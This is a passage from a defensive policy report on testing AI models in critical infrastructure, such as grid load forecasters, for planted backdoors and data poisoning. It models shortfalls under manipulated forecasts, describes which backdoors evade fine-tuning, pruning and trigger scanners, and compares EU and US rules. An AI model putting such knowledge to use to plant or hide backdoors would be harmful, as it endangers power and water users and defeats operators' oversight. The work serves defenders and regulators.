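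$$S=\max\big(0,\ D\,[1-1.03\,(1-b)(1-c)]-500\big),$$

where $b$ is how far the backup forecast is below real demand and $c$ is how far below the backup the software lets the model go. Both are fractions. With $D$ at 9,000 MW, the results are:

| Scenario | $b$ | $c$ | Shortage before quick-start generators | Shortage after them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate backup, loose limit | 0% | 10% | 657 MW | 157 MW |
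| Accurate backup, tight limit | 0% | 5% | 194 MW | None |
| Ordinary error in the backup, tight limit | 3% | 5% | 458 MW | None |
| Altered weather data misleads the backup, tight limit | 8% | 5% | 898 MW | 398 MW |

The system fails with the loose limit and passes with the tight one, even when the backup has an ordinary error. It fails again when someone alters the weather data as well as the model. Testing the compromised model and the false weather data separately could have missed this failure, because the 8% error in the backup would do no harm if the main forecast were accurate and the software accepted it.

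The utility could respond by basing the backup on its own thermometers instead of the vendor's weather data. That might return it to the third scenario, where it has only 42 MW to spare. If a 400 MW power station also broke down that evening, the utility would be 358 MW short. It might therefore buy more reserve or tighten the limit further.

A tighter limit causes more false alarms. If the two forecasts legitimately differ by more than 5% on 2% of days, the software will reject a good forecast about seven times a year. The tester should also try forecasts that are too high, which are less likely to cause an outage but could make the utility pay for generators it doesn't need.

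### Short test windows, false alarms and cost

Infrastructure has to keep running. Thapa and colleagues list short testing windows and a low tolerance for false alarms among the main reasons laboratory methods are hard to use there. A utility can't disconnect a city to test its backup. CISA recommends starting on dedicated test infrastructure, where simple simulations can be repeated quickly. Operators can then move to realistic systems with real hardware connected, and test in production only after enough testing elsewhere. Virtual controllers save time when the physical effects don't need modelling.

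Not every test has to be repeated for every update. The operator can automate hash checks, version comparisons and paired-input tests to run overnight. The result of testing the worst permitted output depends on the model's permissions and the surrounding system, so it still holds after an update that changes neither. The operator has to repeat that test when someone gives the model a new tool, raises a limit or removes a backup. Planted-backdoor exercises and manual fallback drills might take place once a year, preferably when demand is low.

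An operator may not have even one night to test an urgent security fix. The operator could then install it with reduced permissions, for example by letting the model display recommendations but not act on them, and run the remaining tests while it is in use.

False alarms use up staff time and can cause harm if the response is drastic. Suppose an operator receives monthly updates for 20 models and its tests wrongly flag 5% of clean updates. That produces 12 false alarms a year, or 24 days of work if each takes two days to investigate. CISA advises comparing the number of false positives with how often the real problem occurs. In the forecaster example, a manipulation once every 20 years would mean about 140 false alarms for each real one, so staff might learn to ignore alarms.

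An operator can set a low threshold for investigating or using a safe backup, and require stronger evidence before taking an action that could interrupt the service. Using a backup forecast for a day loses some accuracy, while shutting down a water plant could leave people without water. CISA's fictional example of a generator-maintenance system also requires false alarms to be rare and to give staff enough context to act.

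AI may make some exercises cheaper. AFCEA's *AI Reinvents Complex Cyber Attack Replication for Critical Infrastructure Protection* describes ALOHA, a system that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory developed with Anthropic. ALOHA uses Claude to reproduce complex cyber attacks so that defenders can study them, which normally takes a lot of time and money. It could help with the conventional parts of a combined test, such as an intrusion into a vendor's network, but using it would add another AI supplier that could interfere with the test.

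Small utilities could share much of the remaining cost. Reese and colleagues recommend that a dedicated AI red team or a certification body test models before they enter critical systems. One such body could run the model tests for all of a vendor's customers, though a gap in its methods would affect all of them. Each operator would still have to test its own permissions, fallback and staff response, because these differ from site to site.

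### Testbeds and exercises so far

Several existing programmes cover parts of this plan. Mjölnir, launched in April 2026, examines how likely an energy model is to behave unsafely, reveal private data or keep working when something fails or is compromised. Its users have to upload the model, so a utility with a hosted or sealed product would need the vendor's cooperation. Stormbreaker, announced in July, can vary an agent's instructions, tools and surroundings. The U.S. Department of Energy presents it as a way to study how defenders and adversaries might use AI. Neither testbed's announcement gives test results or mentions planted backdoors.

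Large grid exercises test the human response. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation's information-sharing centre runs one, GridEx, every two years, most recently in November 2025. More than 370 organisations practised their emergency plans at the same time, 48% more than in 2023 (American Public Power Association, 2025). RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026) describes a scenario involving a sporting event, drones and military threats, and does not mention compromised AI.

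TrojAI planted backdoors in large numbers of models, but tested detectors and repairs rather than control-room responses. Chen and colleagues traced a backdoor from the training data to its effects on a simulated network's costs and voltages, but their simulation had no operators who could question the forecast. To combine these approaches, testers would plant a backdoor in a realistic infrastructure model, let it through the approval process, and time how long staff took to contain it.

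The next GridEx, planned for 2027, would be a good opportunity to try the last part of this on a large scale. The organisers could give many utilities the same false forecast for the same evening. Each would have to notice the error, switch to its fallback and find out whether its neighbours still had any reserves to share.

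## What do laws, standards and official guidance require?

Few of the tests in the previous section are compulsory. From December 2027, the European Union's AI Act will require some vendors to protect their systems against data and model poisoning. Other binding rules in Europe and the United States require companies to manage supplier risks more generally. None of these rules prescribes a test for backdoors. Government agencies and standards bodies give more detailed advice, but companies have to follow it only if a contract or a regulator requires them to.

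### The AI Act's cybersecurity duty

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, places its main technical duties on the providers of "high-risk" systems, meaning the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name. *Article 15*, published by the European Commission, sets out the cybersecurity duty. High-risk systems must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. Providers must also take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

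A vendor that builds a pump monitor on a downloaded model would therefore have to consider whether someone had planted a backdoor in that model. Article 15 doesn't specify how to check for one. The vendor must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but it doesn't have to declare how many planted backdoors its tests would catch.

The phrase "unauthorised third parties" fits an intruder but not a vendor that sabotages its own product, and it may not fit an employee with legitimate access to the weights. A customer worried about either would have to rely on its contract and on other laws.

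The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties for infrastructure AI from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). High-risk AI inside products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028, and this later date could apply to a hospital's patient-risk model. Lawmakers also removed AI in machinery from the direct scope of the high-risk rules, and the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to machinery law by the same date.

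Many older systems will be exempt for longer. A vendor that sells the first unit of a pump controller in November 2027 can keep selling identical units for years without meeting Article 15. The duty begins only when the vendor makes a significant change to the design, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. It is unclear whether a routine update that replaces the controller's AI model would count as a significant change.

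### Which infrastructure AI is high-risk

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes "safety components" in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), published in May, interpret that phrase narrowly. The AI must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and the operator must be one that its government has formally identified as critical. The draft excludes AI that only informs people or improves efficiency, and AI used solely for cybersecurity.

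The draft's examples of high-risk systems include a water-pressure sensor that uses AI and a system that adjusts traffic lights. For electricity, McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* reports that the draft includes AI that looks for anomalies in grid data to monitor load distribution, stability or shutdown procedures, but excludes demand forecasting where other systems handle the core safety functions. The load forecaster in the previous section would therefore probably fall outside Article 15, even though a false forecast can leave a grid short of power.

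The draft also advises considering any backup that could prevent the harm, and it excludes a tool that predicts maintenance needs on gas pipelines because separate safety systems keep working. This is reasonable for ordinary faults, but a backup is a weaker reason for an exemption if it shares data with the model and an attacker could alter that data.

The definition of a safety component could still change. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a system can qualify either because its purpose is to reduce a danger or because its failure would create one. The July amendment kept the second route. A regulator could therefore argue that a forecasting system whose failure would black out a hospital is a safety component, but the infrastructure chapter of the European Commission's draft guidelines accepts only systems with a protective function. The Commission's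 *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI general principles* (2026) say that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

### Who checks, and what suppliers owe

Under the Act, providers of infrastructure AI, such as systems for grids or water supply, assess their own compliance, and no outside body has to approve their systems before they go on sale. Of the uses on the Act's high-risk list, only biometric systems currently involve independent assessors, according to the European Parliament and Council's amendment. National authorities can investigate later and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, with the higher limit applying to large companies. A provider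 could sincerely conclude that its model complies because it passed accuracy tests, but the backdoored stop-sign detector in the BadNets experiment would have passed those tests too.

The Act gives providers some help in getting information from their suppliers. A provider and a company that supplies it with a model, tool or service must agree in writing what information and technical access the supplier will give, and the July amendment lets authorities fine companies that don't. The rule exempts free and open-source components other than general-purpose AI models. That exemption covers tools like LiteLLM and Microsoft's agent-framework, both of which attackers compromised in 2026. Their maintainers would owe a vendor nothing under this rule, though the vendor would still be responsible for its finished system.

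Since August 2025, developers of the largest general-purpose models, those that pose "systemic risk", have had to carry out adversarial testing and protect the models adequately against cyber attacks. A utility benefits indirectly if its assistant runs on such a model. But the developer tests for large-scale risks to society, and has no reason to check whether the names of one utility's substations act as triggers.

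### NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act

NIS2, an EU directive from 2022, places duties on medium-sized and large operators in sectors such as energy, transport, water and health. EU countries had until October 2024 to write it into national law, and many were late. Operators must manage the security of their supply chains, taking into account how each direct supplier develops its products. They must also have procedures for judging whether their own security measures work. If a significant incident occurs, they must warn the authorities within 24 hours and give a fuller notification within 72 hours.

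NIS2's duties apply whether or not the AI Act classifies a system as high-risk, so they cover the load forecaster even though Article 15 probably does not. But the supply-chain duty focuses on direct suppliers. A utility has to consider the company that sold it the forecaster, but that company may have used another company's model and a third company's weather data. The reporting duty also depends on someone recognising the incident, which is difficult when a manipulated forecast looks like an ordinary bad one.

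The Cyber Resilience Act covers manufacturers of hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. They have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026. The remaining duties start on 11 December 2027 and include checking third-party components, testing products' security regularly, and keeping a software bill of materials. That inventory must include at least the "top-level" dependencies, meaning the packages the manufacturer chose directly. An inventory that lists only these could miss an indirect dependency, as LiteLLM was for some of its users. The law generally does not cover a model that customers use only as an online service, unless the model forms part of a product.

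Complying with the Cyber Resilience Act can also satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. The July amendment repeats this rule in the AI Act to make it more visible. The rule saves manufacturers from proving the same thing twice, but it risks letting an assessment designed for conventional software replace one designed for AI. The Cyber Resilience Act's preamble reduces that risk by including data poisoning among the risks that manufacturers of high-risk AI should consider, but it doesn't specify any particular test.

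### Electricity rules and NIST's work in the United States

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. The supply-chain standard, CIP-013, requires a utility to have a plan for assessing the risks of what it buys. Version 2 took effect in October 2022. The plan must cover how vendors will report security incidents and known vulnerabilities, and how the utility will verify that software and updates are genuine and unaltered. A senior manager must approve the plan at least every 15 months.

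Verifying updates would catch a file swapped on its way to the utility, but not a backdoor added before the vendor signed the model. CIP-013 also doesn't bind vendors. The terms of a contract, and whether the vendor keeps to them, are outside its scope, so a utility can comply even if its vendor refuses to disclose anything about a model.

The standard's scope leaves out much of the AI in this field. It covers control systems in NERC's medium- and high-impact categories, and a computer generally counts as part of such a system only if its failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes. A model that operates circuit breakers from a transmission control centre would probably qualify. A day-ahead forecaster probably wouldn't, because the harm comes hours later. Most local distribution networks are outside NERC's standards. The US government can also exclude a supplier, as it tried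 to do with Anthropic, but this doesn't establish how to test the models that remain allowed.

NIST's work is mostly voluntary for private companies. The 2025 edition of its adversarial machine-learning taxonomy classifies attacks by stage and by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and gives each attack a code. The Australian Signals Directorate matches data poisoning to five of these codes and model poisoning to three. A utility could use the codes in a contract to specify which attacks a vendor must test for, since "tested against poisoning" might mean testing for only one of the eight.

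In August 2025 NIST also proposed a set of "overlays", which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI. They would cover the use of generative AI, predictive models, single agents and groups of agents, with a separate set for developers. US federal agencies must apply the general catalogue to their own systems, but it is voluntary for a private water company. Such controls usually describe what an organisation should achieve, such as verifying where a component came from, and let it choose the method.

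### What the voluntary guidance asks for

The Australian Signals Directorate's October 2025 guidance on AI supply chains deals with poisoning most directly. It describes backdoors and asks organisations how they know that nobody has maliciously modified their data or models. It recommends identifying every supplier and subcontractor, asking vendors about AI features they add to existing products, and writing security requirements into contracts. It also notes that a checksum or signature can't reveal changes made before publication.

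Its brief advice on testing is that organisations should test a model at the start, then periodically compare its answers with expected or past results. This could reveal a model that has become worse in general, but probably not one that misbehaves only when triggered. The guidance also suggests pruning, compressing or fine-tuning a model to disrupt malicious changes, but claims only that these methods can reduce some attacks. Backdoors have survived fine-tuning and pruning, and compression can even activate a backdoor.

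The guidance cites research from 2025 in which about a quarter of organisations had been victims of AI data poisoning. That figure is hard to interpret because the guidance warns that poisoning can be difficult to detect and doesn't explain how the organisations knew it had happened to them.

CISA and its partners wrote their December 2025 guidance specifically for OT. They advise operators to demand that vendors give explicit details of a product's AI features, supply a software bill of materials, and disclose where they host their models. They mention data poisoning as a risk to include in threat models and to guard against in OT data. They also judge that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. Following this advice would prevent a lot of harm whether or not a model had a backdoor.

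CISA's guidance, which is voluntary, recommends regular red teaming (in which testers act as attackers), a non-AI fallback, and tests that move in stages towards production. Its testing chapter doesn't mention triggers, planted behaviour or comparisons between versions. An operator could follow each stage carefully and still approve a backdoored model, because testing on more realistic equipment doesn't make a rare trigger more likely to appear.

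ETSI, a European standards organisation, published a baseline for AI security in 2025, based on a UK government code of practice, and made it a full European Standard in early 2026. Companies that claim to meet it have more specific duties than those in the two guidance documents. Developers must security-test a model before releasing it, publish hashes of its components, and treat a major update as a new version that needs new tests. Operators must also test before deployment. The baseline warns that public training data may be poisoned and says developers should record where they got it. But it doesn't specify which backdoors a test should look for or how many it should find. CISA lists the baseline among the leading AI security standards, but notes that current AI standards mostly suit office IT rather than OT.

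### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Who is bound | Components covered | Test required | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI, from December 2027 for infrastructure | The AI system, its training data and pre-trained components | No specific test | The provider, with later checks by national authorities |
| NIS2 | Medium-sized and large operators in listed sectors | The operator's systems and its direct suppliers | An assessment of whether security measures work | National authorities |
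| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of connected products, fully from December 2027 | The product and the components inside it | Regular security tests, with no set method | Usually the manufacturer, with outside assessors for some products |
| CIP-013 | Owners and operators of the high-voltage grid | Hardware, software and services for the more important control systems | A check that software is genuine and unaltered | NERC, its regional bodies and FERC |
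| NIST taxonomy and AI overlays | No private operator | Data, models and the software around them | None | Nobody, unless a contract or agency adopts them |
| October 2025 guidance | Nobody | Data, models, software, hardware and outside services | Advises comparing answers with expected or past results | Nobody |
| December 2025 guidance | Nobody | AI connected to OT, including AI inside vendors' products | Advises staged tests and red teaming | Nobody |
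| ETSI baseline | Companies that adopt it or accept it in a contract | Data, models, software and infrastructure | Security tests before release, before deployment and after major updates | Whoever the contract names |

### Should rules prescribe the tests?

EU lawmakers intended separate technical standards to supply the detail that Article 15 leaves out. Those standards were late, as were many of the national authorities that would enforce the Act. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union give both delays as reasons for the postponement, having concluded that companies faced a heavier burden than expected. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says that standards make it easier to turn legal requirements into practical procedures. Without them, a vendor that had to comply in August 2026 would have had to guess what an authority would accept.

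Words such as "appropriate" also let the duty vary with the danger, which Lewis Silkin's *AI contracts* describes as an element of proportionality. A model that controls chlorine in drinking water should be tested more thoroughly than one that schedules repairs to office heating. CISA makes a similar point about infrastructure, where each sector has its own safety procedures and the time available for a decision varies greatly. Operators also have reason to want flexibility, given short testing windows, false alarms and limited access to vendors' models.

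A legally required detector could also become obsolete quickly. The *Localize-and-Detect* experiments showed that a scanner that looks for trigger phrases can miss backdoors that have no such phrase. If a law named such a scanner, vendors might stop looking for backdoors once a model passed it, and attackers could read the law and design backdoors that the scanner would miss.

Critics of the flexible wording worry that nobody can tell whether a company has complied. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the Act's provisions on both subjects. Compliance is harder to judge when providers assess themselves, because a provider that does little testing finds few problems and has a cheaper product, which customers can't easily compare with a more careful competitor's. Voluntary guidance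 protects small operators least, although they most need a rule to cite when a vendor refuses to cooperate.

Experience with CIP-013 supports some of this criticism. The standard lets each utility design its own plan, and in September 2025 FERC ordered NERC to strengthen its supply-chain standards because of gaps in how utilities identified and responded to risks. The order shows that requiring a plan can still leave important parts of it undone. But it addressed supplier risks in general, so it isn't evidence that a compulsory backdoor test would work.

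A rule could require evidence on a specific question without prescribing the test method. For example, a regulator could require each operator to show what happens when a model gives the worst output its permissions allow, and how long staff take to contain it. That requirement would still apply if someone invented a new kind of backdoor, and an inspector could check the result without understanding the model's weights. Regulators could also require vendors to report how many planted backdoors their approval process caught, with an independent body choosing new backdoors each year. The main difficulties would be paying for tests at small utilities and keeping the results secret, since a list of outputs that would cause a blackout would be very useful to an attacker.
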